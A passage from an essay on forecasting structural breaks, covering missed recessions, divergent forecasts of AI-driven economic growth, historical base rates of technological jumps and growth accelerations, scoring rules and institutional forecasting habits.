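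The signal's success before that was partly luck. The spread turned negative in 2019 and a recession followed in 2020, but the cause was a pandemic that bond investors had not foreseen. Then, in the first half of 2022, official figures at the time had GDP falling for two quarters. Rudebusch and Williams's rule counts any quarter of falling GDP as a recession quarter, yet the spread had been clearly positive throughout 2021. (The committee that officially dates American recessions did not count this episode as one.)

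The 2023 episode also suggests that An and colleagues undercount false alarms. Most central forecasts for that year were for weak growth rather than a fall in annual GDP, so they do not meet the paper's definition of a false alarm, even though businesses and newspapers spent months preparing for a recession.

### Unpredictable turning points or unused information

Economists may miss recessions because turning points are unpredictable, in which case even a forecaster who used the evidence perfectly would miss most of them. They may also underuse what they know, in which case a better method could catch many more. Both explanations have good support, but at different forecast horizons.

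Unpredictability probably explains most of the failure to forecast recessions a year or more ahead. The yield spread has one of the best records of any single indicator, yet it improved on the base rate only modestly, and when economists finally agreed with its recession signal, the recession did not come. Private and official forecasters made nearly the same errors despite working for different employers. This is easier to explain if the information needed to predict recessions did not exist, though the forecasters also read each other's forecasts.

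The difficulty of predicting financial crises does not seem to explain why economists miss recessions. When An and colleagues left out recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis, the pattern of forecasts hardly changed.

Underused information matters much more once a downturn is close or has begun. By April of a recession year, economists could have removed about half of their average error by allowing for their tendency to cut forecasts too little. Underuse also explains why their forecasts four quarters ahead did worse than the base rate, an average that takes no special insight to quote. In 2008 it probably worsened forecasts of the slump's depth, because figures on debt and risky lending were available to anyone who thought banks mattered for growth.

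Like warnings of food shortages, some recession forecasts may prevent what they predict, for instance by prompting a central bank to cut interest rates. But this can't explain much of the record. Successful warnings would usually appear in the data as false alarms, and forecasts made in April of the previous year wrongly predicted a recession in only eight of the 1,153 years without one.

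## Economists' forecasts of growth from artificial intelligence

Economists find out within a year or two if they have missed a recession, but their forecasts of growth from artificial intelligence (AI) will take much longer to check, and opinions differ far more. Most official forecasters expect the American economy to grow by about 2% a year for the rest of the 2020s. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could raise growth to 10–15% a year. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) also quotes predictions from AI researchers of 30% and even 100%. If growth comes anywhere near these rates, official forecasters will have missed one of the largest breaks in economic history; otherwise, the AI industry's predictions will be false alarms like the nuclear forecasts of 1974.

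### What economists expect

The most detailed evidence comes from a survey by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 401 members of the public, and 38 superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments). Answering the questions took about eight hours on average.

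Respondents gave a probability to each of three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030. An ability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as people, but businesses did not need to have adopted it. The table shows part of each description and the economists' answers.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Does half of freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | Does almost all jobs that take five days | Surpasses all freelance engineers |
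| Research | Reviews literature like a capable PhD student | Runs labs that make rapid advances in solar cells | Does years of research in months or days |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Do dishes as quickly as people | Help in any home or factory |
| Average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Median forecast of US growth, 2025–29 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |

Weighting the three growth forecasts by their probabilities gives just under 2.5% a year, close to the economists' median of 2.5% when they gave a single forecast. Eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues used for comparison were lower, at 1.9% to 2.1%. For 2045–49 the economists again expected 2.5%, while the two comparable forecasts were 1.3% and 1.6%. The economists therefore expect AI to help growth, but their central forecast implies no break from recent growth, because the economy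 had already grown by 2.4% a year in 2021–25.

More surprisingly, the economists expected growth of only 3.5% a year in 2045–49 even if AI progressed rapidly and had surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks some 15 years earlier. That is slower than American growth from 1951 to 1973, which averaged 4.1% a year. On these forecasts, the economy in 2050 would be 25% larger than in their ordinary forecast. The economists were very unsure, though, and their typical 80% range for annual growth in 2045–49 ran from 1% to 7%.

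The sample may be unrepresentative, because only 147 (3%) of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted completed the survey. The researchers corrected the economists' results for experience and location, which changed the results little, but they could not correct for opinions about AI.

### Whether the dispute is about AI or economics

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham compared many published forecasts and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". In his view, people who expect explosive growth do so mainly because they expect much better AI.

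Karger and colleagues found the opposite. Their groups gave similar probabilities of slow progress: 38% for AI experts, 39% for economists, 41% for the public and 45% for superforecasters. They differed more about the effect of rapid progress on growth in 2045–49, with median growth forecasts ranging from 3.5% for economists to 5.3% for AI experts. Among economists, disagreement over the effects of a given level of AI accounted for 16% of the total variation in growth forecasts for 2030, while disagreement over how capable AI would be accounted for 0.3%. Most of the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty.

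The 0.3% is small partly because these economists think AI progress has little effect on growth. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. The difference between those probabilities changes the overall forecast by 0.13 points if rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, but it would change the forecast by about 1.7 points if rapid progress meant growth of 15%.

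The rapid description also has no upper limit. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two people could both choose it while one imagined AI slightly above the threshold and the other far beyond it. Cunningham may therefore still be right about the wider dispute, which includes people with more extreme expectations than almost anyone in the survey.

### What each growth rate requires

A simple calculation shows what each side has to assume. Suppose the economy needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, AI does some of them at no cost, and the people it replaces all move to the remaining tasks. If AI takes over a share a of the work, output is multiplied by

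1 / (1 − a)

If AI takes over half of the work, output doubles, and if it takes over nine-tenths, output rises tenfold. The next table includes ordinary growth of 2% a year and shows how much of today's work AI would have to take over within ten years.

| Average growth | Who expects or describes it | Output after ten years (now = 100) | Share of work AI takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Economists' central forecast | 128 | 5% |
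| 3.5% | Economists, for the late 2040s after rapid progress | 141 | 14% |
| 10% | Bottom of Amodei's range | 259 | 53% |
| 15% | Top of Amodei's range | 405 | 70% |
| 30% | A common definition of explosive growth | 1,379 | 91% |

Economists who expect 3.5% growth after rapid progress in AI must assume that businesses hand over only about a seventh of their work to it in a decade, even though it could do most of that work as cheaply as people. Those who expect 30% growth must assume that AI takes over nine-tenths of the work, including most physical work. Growth also stays high only while AI keeps taking over more work, and for it to remain at 30%, the share left to people would have to halve about every three years.

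Actual growth could be lower than this calculation implies, because AI is not free and many of the people it replaces may not find other work. It could be higher if tasks can partly substitute for each other. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which uses a model built at Anthropic, assumes that they can. Under that assumption, free automation of half of all work would quadruple output instead of doubling it.

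Their model runs to 2030 and has three scenarios, without probabilities. In the extreme scenario, AI does nearly a third of the economy's work by 2030, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). GDP is 32% larger than it would have been without AI, and growth reaches 15% a year. The formula above would make the economy 50% larger, so costs and unemployment reduce the gain. *AI and explosive growth redux*, from the research institute Epoch AI, describes a model in which growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks. Growth is so high in these models because the change happens within a few years. The same amount of automation spread over thirty years would add only about one percentage point a year.

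### The case for expecting little change

Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since the late nineteenth century, even as electricity, cars and computers spread. The economist Tyler Cowen makes this point in Marginal Revolution's *The forthcoming rate of economic growth?* (2022), replying to a prediction that American growth would exceed 20% within ten years. The changes that began around 1870 created an entirely different world within fifty years, yet he knows of no extreme growth figures from that period.

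This is a good reason to start with a low prior, but the sample contains only a few technologies of that importance. The steady 2% also doesn't mean that electricity had no effect. As with Indian crop yields before the new wheat, growth might have slowed if a new technology had not arrived when the gains from older ones were running out. AI could similarly keep growth at 2% while the population ages.

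Many of the economists surveyed also expected slow adoption. They pointed out that earlier technologies took decades to raise productivity after coming into wide use, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey. Power stations, data centres and robot factories take years to build. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu similarly wrote, in a Kent Clark Center poll of leading economists, that complex organisations need time to perfect and adopt new applications.

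Moll and Imas accept that AI's abilities are growing explosively but doubt that economic growth will reach 10% a year in the next 10 to 15 years. They argue that this would require five things: AI must automate work quickly across the whole economy, people must keep spending heavily on what it automates, there must be buyers for the output and firms willing to invest, AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much value, and automated research must cause explosive technological progress. If each had a 70% chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be 17%. They are probably not independent, since AI good enough to automate research would also help automate everything else, so multiplying their chances would understate the chance of all five.

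The second condition is the bottleneck from the calculation above. When AI makes some goods very cheap, people spend a larger share of their money on things that still need human work or scarce land and materials. Further progress in producing the cheap goods then adds less and less to GDP.

Moll and Imas also recommend thinking about how well off people will be instead of how fast the economy will grow. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by only 4.7% a year, while one that grows by 16.6% a year becomes ten times as large over the same period. They consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline, though they do not offer it as a forecast. That rate is still about twice the official forecasts, and if it lasted it would be a clear break from past growth.

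### The case for expecting a break

Many of the low estimates treat AI as a one-time improvement. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two well-known papers from 2024, one by Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, that use the same formula. In simplified form it is

productivity gain = share of the economy's work affected × average saving on that work

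If AI affects 5% of work and saves 15% of its cost, productivity rises by 0.75% in total, or less than 0.1% a year over a decade. If it affects 25% and saves 35%, the gain is about 0.8% a year. Acemoglu's estimate of around 0.07 percentage points a year differs from Aghion and Bunel's estimate of 0.5 to 1.3 in much the same way.

Even the higher estimate started from a list of tasks that GPT-4, a model released in 2023, could perform with additional software. The formula works for any list, but its result becomes outdated when AI can perform tasks that aren't on the list. A forecaster could update the list every year and still assume that AI stops improving after each update. The International Energy Agency's solar forecasts had the same fault for years.

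A more ambitious argument is that AI could speed up its own development and everyone else's research. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) explain how this might restore a kind of growth that existed before birth rates fell. An economy that doubles its workers and machines can produce about twice as much, and more than that if the extra workers also discover better methods that everyone can use. A richer society could once support more people, who found more ideas, which made it richer again. This loop weakened when people in rich countries chose to have fewer children. But companies can copy AI workers as fast as they can build computers, so an economy could again turn its output into more workers. Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections, including regulation and physical bottlenecks, and conclude that none decisively rules out growth ten times as fast as today's.

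Research may have bottlenecks too. Korinek and colleagues find that faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030, even in their extreme scenario, because laboratories still need people for physical tasks and new ideas take time to accumulate. They call this a probable lower bound, since the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, written for the public, describes the same extreme scenario as probably driven by AI systems that improve themselves. The two descriptions are compatible only because the model assumes the speed of AI progress, so it is not evidence that self-improvement will happen.

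People who expect explosive growth also argue from history. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate published in Asterisk, Tamay Besiroglu says that growth accelerated after the invention of farming and again with the Industrial Revolution, so another acceleration of that size would fit the long-run pattern. He also mentions poorer countries that grew at double-digit rates while catching up with richer ones. The argument from past accelerations depends on whether one measures them as ratios or in percentage points, and history doesn't show which is right. If growth rose from 0.1% a year before the Industrial Revolution to 3% afterwards, it rose thirtyfold, and a further tenfold increase looks modest. But that was a rise of only 2.9 percentage points, and going from 3% to 30% would be a rise of 27 points, more than nine times as large.

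Bayesian Investor, a superforecaster who took part in the survey, put the chance of rapid AI progress at 49% and expected growth of 32% a year between 2030 and 2050. In *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), Bayesian Investor argues that the other participants relied too heavily on the most familiar historical base rates. Karger and colleagues also consider this possible, because the survey displayed historical data prominently beside the questions. Bayesian Investor also thinks slow adoption will matter less once AI can run new companies that compete with the old ones.

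Many of the boldest forecasts come from people who work at AI companies and so have a stake in the technology. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar stake in nuclear power, and its forecasts were far too high. People at AI companies know more about AI than outsiders, but Moll and Imas suspect that these insiders extrapolate from their own surroundings, where AI has changed work most.

### Forecasters' record on AI capability

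Skilled forecasters have often underestimated AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which included questions about AI's performance on standard tests. When the institute scored the early results in 2025, it found that on four questions about AI, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and experts had given 24.6%. One of these outcomes was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance of this at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%.

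All four outcomes came from the same few years of rapid progress, so they are weaker evidence than four independent misses would be. But the errors were all in the same direction, and extending the trend would have been more accurate.

Forecasting itself is a more recent test. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, and he suspected that they might be the wrong tool. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) explains why, by August 2026, he thought they were close to competing. A month earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had announced that AI was probably level with skilled forecasters on the institute's own test. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, notes that people who extrapolate trends had long expected AI to overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027.

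Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

This record is a good reason to think that the economists' 14% probability of rapid progress is too low, but it is much weaker evidence about growth. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people with good records on AI earned them by taking trends in capability seriously, and that their predictions about politics and culture were mostly worse. Replacing the economists' probabilities with those of the superforecaster who expected 32% growth (3% slow, 48% moderate and 49% rapid), while keeping the economists' growth rate for each case, raises their overall forecast only from 2.5%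 to 2.9%. A much higher forecast therefore requires a different view of what capable AI does to the economy.

### AI and the economy by December 2026

The slow description requires success on half of the jobs that take one day, and AI has already passed that level in software. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, in hours of skilled human work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that public models can reach 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025, and that the figure is doubling about every 3.6 months.

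The moderate description requires success on almost all five-day jobs, or about 40 hours. If a model needs a 50% time horizon ten times as long, about 400 hours, to be that reliable, the trend would reach it around the start of 2028, almost three years before the survey's deadline. But METR's tasks are mostly software problems with checkable answers, and real clients often want things that are harder to specify. The tasks also provide no evidence about robots, which the survey's descriptions include.

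METR found some evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. In another November report, based on access to Anthropic's internal data, it estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. AI's help with research probably caused most of the increase. The finding supports the first step of the argument for explosive growth. But the estimate covers only one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

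Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effects on jobs and overall productivity appeared small so far. They attributed a recent rise in productivity growth mostly to causes that came before AI was in wide use. Investment in data centres had climbed sharply, but most firms used AI little or not at all. The economists did most of this work in June 2026, so it doesn't cover the latest models.

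Software production already shows a bottleneck. The researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to an MIT Sloan article of September 2026. Releases would rise by 30% if coding had been about 36% of the work and became 2.8 times as fast while everything else took as long as before. The other work includes deciding what to build, testing it and getting it to customers. AI may speed up those tasks later, and some of the extra code may be worth less.

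AI's small effects on growth so far are weak evidence against a later break in the trend. In Korinek and colleagues' model, almost all the difference between the modest and extreme scenarios appears after 2027. Someone who considered the two equally likely at the start of 2026 should still have considered them about equally likely after a year of ordinary growth. How quickly firms adopt AI is a better early sign.

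In newer surveys, expectations about AI have also changed faster than expectations about growth. In February 2026 another Forecasting Research Institute panel thought rapid progress more likely than respondents to the main survey had, but made almost the same economic forecasts. In the institute's more recent results, roughly four in five people in every group expected no great change between 2026 and the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). The general public may expect more. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults about AI's abilities and adoption and put the median answers into their model, which projected that GDP in 2030 would be about 8% higher than without AI.

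Official forecasts have stayed close to the trend. In September 2026, Federal Reserve officials' median projection for growth in 2027 was 2.4%, according to The News International's *Elon Musk’s 2027 AI forecast* (2026). Musk, who owns an AI company, said it could reach 4%. One year of 4% growth would not show that AI had made the rest of the economy more productive, because spending on data centres can by itself raise GDP for a while.

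Moll and Imas have bet that American GDP per person will not grow by 15% or more in any year through 2033. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that the bet measures growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a slump does not count. It also reports that the economist Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against such a year. At those odds, someone betting on such a year breaks even if its chance is 20%. But if growth rose to 6% and stayed there, Moll and Imas would win their bet even though nearly every official forecast would have missed the change.

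## How often breaks happen, and when a strong prior against them pays

People mostly remember a forecast because it failed. A collection of famous misses therefore makes forecasts that no break will come look much less accurate than they are, as in the earlier example of the historian who studied only the years with breaks.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) analyzes this selection problem formally and finds that choosing cases by their outcome is incompatible with the usual methods of evaluating forecasts. If critics look only at disasters that happened, a forecaster does best by predicting disaster every time. Famous false alarms are selected by outcome too, because people remember Ehrlich's famine predictions for how wrong they were. We can learn from the seven cases how forecasters go wrong, but not how often doubt is justified. To measure that, someone has to define a break first and then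 count every one in a sample.

### Jumps in technology

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by a research group that studies the future of AI, covers 38 trends in technology, such as the height of the tallest building and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The researchers measured jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, a quantity that had been rising by 2 a year and then went from 600 to 800 in five years made 100 years of progress in 5, which put it 95 years ahead of its trend. They called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to be a definite departure from it.

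Of the 38 trends, 12 had at least one large, robust jump. Ten events produced all of these jumps, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and nuclear weapons. On average, a trend had such a jump in 0.1% of years, so a forecaster who doubts that next year will bring one is almost always right. But the jumps made up 1.4% of new data points and 14% of total progress.

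AI Impacts (2019) began with about ninety suggestions of possibly abrupt change. The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they regard their rates as a loose upper bound. Some famous inventions had less abrupt effects than their reputations suggest. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that penicillin caused no jump in the trend of American syphilis deaths, which were already falling fast.

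The number of breaks also depends on which growth curve researchers assume. Two measures of the size of the Royal Navy's largest ships show 17 jumps of at least ten years' progress if growth is assumed to be linear or exponential, but none if it is assumed to be hyperbolic, meaning that it approaches infinity at a fixed date. The hyperbolic curve fits the past better, but it implied ships of unlimited size by about the late 1860s.

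Grace noticed a fairly sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump in level. A jump can also leave the growth rate unchanged, and she describes the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should consider changing the slope of the forecast as well as its starting point.

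### Growth accelerations in countries

National economies allow a less selective count, because researchers can include most of the world's larger countries. In *Growth Accelerations* (2004), Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik searched for accelerations in 110 countries between 1957 and 1992. They counted cases where growth in output per person rose by at least 2 percentage points, to at least 3.5% a year, over eight years. Output also had to exceed its earlier peak, which ruled out simple recoveries.

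They found 83 accelerations in 3,097 country-years when one could have begun, a rate of 2.7% a year, or about a one-in-four chance per decade. Using a period of five years instead of eight gave 125 accelerations, and using ten years gave 37. When they checked 56 of the accelerations against World Bank figures, 10 no longer qualified. Haiti's output per person after 1990 grew by 12.7% a year in one of the two datasets and shrank by 5.0% a year in the other.

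Accelerations were very hard to predict. A statistical model based on export and import prices, political change and economic reform gave the accelerations that happened an average probability of only 10%, against 6.6% for all cases. (Both figures are above the annual rate of 2.7% because the model counted three years around each acceleration.) Accelerations accompanied or followed 18% of economic liberalisations, but this count covered a seven-year window, in which any country has a 17% chance of an acceleration. Reform did seem to make lasting accelerations more likely.

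Kar, Pritchett and colleagues, in *Looking for a Break*, counted slowdowns as well, in 125 countries between 1950 and 2010. A standard statistical test found 125 breaks, while their own rule, based on the size of the change in growth, found 314 in the same data. Because the test compares each change with the country's usual volatility, it counted a change of only about one percentage point as a break in Canada, where growth is steady, but missed large swings in Jordan.

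Gootjes, de Haan and colleagues (2024), in *A New Approach for Identifying Growth Accelerations*, set a separate threshold for each country, based on its average growth and volatility. They found 134 accelerations in 181 countries between 1951 and 2023. When they applied the older definition to their data, they found two accelerations in Zimbabwe and none in India. Hausmann and colleagues had listed one for India in 1982, so later data revisions probably changed the result.

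| What counts as a break | Number found | Chance per year | Chance over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, robust jump in a technology trend | 14 | 0.1% | 3% |
| Growth above a country's own threshold for at least 8 years | 134 | 1.0% | 26% |
| Change in growth, up or down, that passes the statistical test | 125 | 1.7% | 40% |
| Growth up by 2 points, to at least 3.5%, over 8 years | 83 | 2.7% | 56% |
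| Change in growth, up or down, above a set size | 314 | 4.2% | 72% |

The annual rates of 1.0%, 1.7% and 4.2% are rough minimums because they are calculated as if every country had data for the whole period. The last column assumes that each year's chance of a break is independent of the others. On every definition, a forecaster should doubt that a break will come next year. Over thirty years, whether a smooth path is a sensible forecast depends on the definition. *The Anatomy of Start-Stop Growth* reports that almost all countries have had at least a decade of rapid growth, and nearly all have also had long periods of very poor growth.

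### Fast growth usually ends

A forecaster who doubts breaks may also expect a booming economy to keep booming, and that expectation has a poor record. Pritchett and Summers (2013), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, compared countries' growth in one decade with their growth in the next. Roughly, they found that

next decade's growth = world average + 0.3 × (this decade's growth − world average)

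If the world average is 2%, forecasters should expect a country growing by 7% a year to grow by 3.5% a year in the next decade. Growth in one decade explained only 6% to 13% of the differences in growth between countries in the next.

They also listed 28 periods in which output per person grew by more than 6% a year. The median length was nine years, although their method could not detect periods shorter than eight. Seven of the 28 were still under way, but leaving them out does not change the median. Of the 21 that had ended, only two were followed by even faster growth. Median growth in the period that followed was 2.1%, about the world average.

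Pritchett and Summers therefore want to reverse the usual burden of proof, so that forecasters assume unusual growth will return to the average and must justify any forecast that it will last. The IMF's October 2013 forecasts carried forward about 48% of the differences in countries' past growth, but only about 26% had persisted over similar periods in earlier data.

Their main example was China, where output per person had grown by 9.7% a year in the 2000s. An equation that also allowed for poor countries catching up gave 5.0% a year for 2013 to 2023. One objection was that China is too large to compare with ordinary countries. They tested this on a sample without China and India and found that growth persisted less in larger countries, though applying the result to China means extrapolating far beyond the sample. On official figures, growth from 2013 to 2023 was between 5% and 6% a year,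 much closer to the equation's result than to the earlier trend.

Extending a trend works well when growth is already close to average. Pritchett and Summers show that someone who extended Denmark's growth rate from before and during the First World War would have forecast its output per person in 2010 to within 1%.

Forecasting a return to the average worked well for national growth but badly for South Korean births, and extending the trend worked for solar costs, so neither method is a safe default for every kind of series. But a forecaster can check how long unusual values have lasted in similar series, as Pritchett and Summers did for growth and Farmer and Lafond did for technology costs.

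### Why accuracy scores barely reward attention to rare breaks

Suppose a careful forecaster works out that a break has a 3% chance, while a colleague always answers 0%. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, hardly separates them. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. The expected scores are:

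always 0%: 0.03 × 1² + 0.97 × 0² = 0.0300

always 3%: 0.03 × 0.97² + 0.97 × 0.03² = 0.0291

The difference is 0.0009. The two forecasters would need to answer about 500 independent questions before the difference was twice its standard error, which would take about 500 years at one question a year. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* reports a gap of 0.017, about 19 times as large, between superforecasters and the best AI systems on a forecasting benchmark.

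The logarithmic score uses the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The table reverses its sign so that lower is better for both scores.

| Answer given every time (true chance 3%) | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0300 | Infinite |
| 0.1% | 0.0299 | 0.208 |
| 3% | 0.0291 | 0.135 |
| 10% | 0.0340 | 0.171 |

If an event has a 3% chance of happening, a forecast of 3% gets the best expected score under both the Brier and logarithmic rules. *The problem with the Brier score* therefore overstates the problem when it argues that the Brier score encourages forecasters to give very small or zero probabilities. But the Brier score does give them little reason to do the work needed to get from 0% to 3%. It also penalizes a forecast of 10% more than one of 0%, whereas under the logarithmic score 10% is a better forecast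 than 0.1%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the logarithmic score for people who need to distinguish very low probabilities from extremely low ones.

The drawback is that a single wrong 0% forecast permanently ruins a forecaster's record, however good the rest is. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) responds that there are separate reasons never to give zero probability to something possible.

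### When to prepare for an unlikely break

Someone who uses a forecast has to decide whether to act on it. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth taking on average when

probability of the loss > C / L

Suppose a country that imports its food can spend $10 million on a grain reserve that would prevent $1 billion of damage if supplies broke down. The threshold for buying the reserve is a 1% chance of a breakdown (10 / 1,000). If the chance is 3%, the expected damage without the reserve is $30 million, so the government should buy it. A forecaster who says that no breakdown will happen has a 97% chance of being right, but the government is still right to prepare. Over a hundred such decisions, it would spend $1 billion and prevent about $3 billion of damage, though about 97 of the purchases would look like a waste afterwards. If the reserve cost $50 million instead,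 the threshold would be 5% and the government should not buy it.

*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes a scoring rule that depends only on whether the forecast probability is above or below such a threshold. For the government with the 1% threshold, raising the forecast from 0% to 3% changes the decision, although it barely changes the Brier score. Raising it from 3% to 10% does not change the decision. Someone with a 20% threshold would do nothing at any of these probabilities, so they lose nothing by reading only a central case that leaves out the break.

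A strong prior against breaks is therefore most useful when acting on a warning is expensive compared with the loss it would prevent. In the early 1970s, American utilities ordered reactors to prepare for a boom in demand, and cancelling them later cost billions. The precaution can also do harm. If the United States had followed the Paddocks' advice and withheld food from India, people would have died whether or not the brothers were right about the famine.

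The rule is less useful for extreme losses, because the forecaster must estimate a tiny probability accurately. If the loss is $1 trillion and the precaution costs $10 million, the threshold is 1 in 100,000. Few forecasters can tell a chance of that size from one in a million, so almost any frightening story would seem to justify the spending. The rule also assumes that the user can survive the loss. A government that could not survive it would reasonably pay more than the rule allows, just as people pay more for insurance than they expect to get back.

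### Choosing a reference class

All these calculations require a probability, and critics object that an unprecedented event has no base rate. The objection has some merit, because nobody can count how often AI has transformed an economy, and any reference class (the set of comparable cases used to calculate a base rate) will differ from the new case in ways that may matter.

A forecaster who refuses to choose a reference class is in effect using the class of ordinary past years. Even if the forecaster gives no probability of a break, they still publish a central case, usually one without the break, and readers act as if the chance of a break were too low to act on. It is better to name the class so that others can suggest a different one.

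Someone who treats AI as one more technology trend could use AI Impacts' rate of 0.1% a year to estimate the chance that American growth will rise sharply and stay high. That gives a 1% chance of such a rise starting in the next ten years.

Another person might use America's own history, in which output per person has grown by about 2% a year for some 150 years. Laplace's rule of succession gives a starting figure for an event that has never happened. After n years without it, the chance that it happens within the next m years is

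m / (n + m + 1)

With n at 150 and m at 10, this is 10 / 161, or about 6%. The rule assumes that every possible annual rate was equally likely before the record began.

A third person might use the richest quarter of countries in Hausmann and colleagues' sample, where accelerations began at a rate of 2.0% a year. That gives a chance of almost 19% over ten years. The estimates differ partly because the study defines an acceleration as something much milder than the growth that some AI researchers predict. By that definition, the United States had an acceleration in 1961, in the middle of the supposedly unbroken 150 years.

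The three people need to argue about the reference class only when a precaution costs between 1% and 19% of the loss it would prevent. A precaution that costs 0.5% of the loss is worth taking under any of their figures, and one that costs 30% is not worth taking under any of them.

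## Which institutional habits help and which do harm

Most forecasting offices follow working rules rather than assigning a probability to a break and building it into their forecasts. Some of those rules amount to setting the probability at zero. For instance, an office that always assumes unchanged laws cannot forecast a break caused by a new law, even if its whole staff expects one.

Most of these rules solve a real problem, and many have worked well somewhere.

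| Habit | What it protects against | Where it failed | When it is reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no new policy | Guessing what politicians will do | Solar installations | Past policy changes pushed in both directions |
| Publish one central case | Readers choosing whichever number suits them | Recessions | Readers would act the same way at any plausible chance of a break |
| Impose a floor or ceiling | Trends that run to absurd results | Solar costs, lifespans | A known cause sets the limit |
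| Assume a return to the norm | Extending a lucky or unlucky spell | South Korean births | Most comparable cases returned, counting those still waiting |
| Revise in small steps | Reacting to noise | Recessions already under way | The new data are noisy |
| Clear results with governments or colleagues | Blunders and eccentric views | The IMF before 2008 | Reviewers check the evidence and have no stake in the answer |
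| Give a small item a crude sub-model | Wasting effort on details | Solar power | The item will still be small when the forecast ends |

### Policy, limits and norms

The habit of assuming that policy won't change does little harm if future laws are as likely to raise a quantity as to lower it. American energy laws have mostly pushed in one direction. According to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026), a review of its past projections, new laws have generally reduced the energy used per dollar of output. Congress also kept extending the tax credits for wind and solar power that the agency's main projection assumed would expire. The projections therefore tended to be too high for energy use and too low for renewables. Nuclear plants also depended on government support, but the surprises there went both ways, and the projections for nuclear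 power stayed fairly close to the outcome.

A forecaster can test a floor or ceiling on the day of publication by comparing it with the best result anyone has achieved. Dublin's limit on life expectancy would have failed this test, and so would two of the solar cost floors. The test is easy but weak, since other solar floors passed it when modellers chose them, yet costs fell below them within a few years. A limit is more trustworthy if it rests on a cause that someone can measure separately, such as the price of the coal that a power station burns. Forecasting without limits isn't safe either, as shown by the curve that implied warships of unlimited size.

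Assuming a return to the norm worked better for forecasting economic growth than for forecasting South Korean births. Pritchett and Summers estimated how quickly growth returns to average using all the countries in their data, including those where it stayed unusual. The UN based its long-run fertility level only on countries where fertility had already recovered. Forecasters who assume a return to the norm should therefore check whether their data include cases where it never happened.

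A single central forecast leaves out information that the forecasters may already have. Early in 2008 the Survey of Professional Forecasters published the chance of a downturn alongside its growth forecast, with almost no extra work.

### Small steps, small items and clearance

How far should a forecaster move when new data arrive? If the errors in the old forecast and the new data are independent, the best estimate closes this share of the gap between them:

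u² / (u² + v²)

In this formula, u is the typical error of the old forecast and v is the typical error of the new data. Suppose the old forecast is 3% growth, the new data imply 1%, and u is 1. If v is also 1, the forecaster should go halfway, to 2%. If v is 2, the forecaster should go only a fifth of the way, to 2.6%. A small revision can therefore be correct, but the forecaster should make all of it at once. Nordhaus's test detects forecasters who spread one revision over several months.

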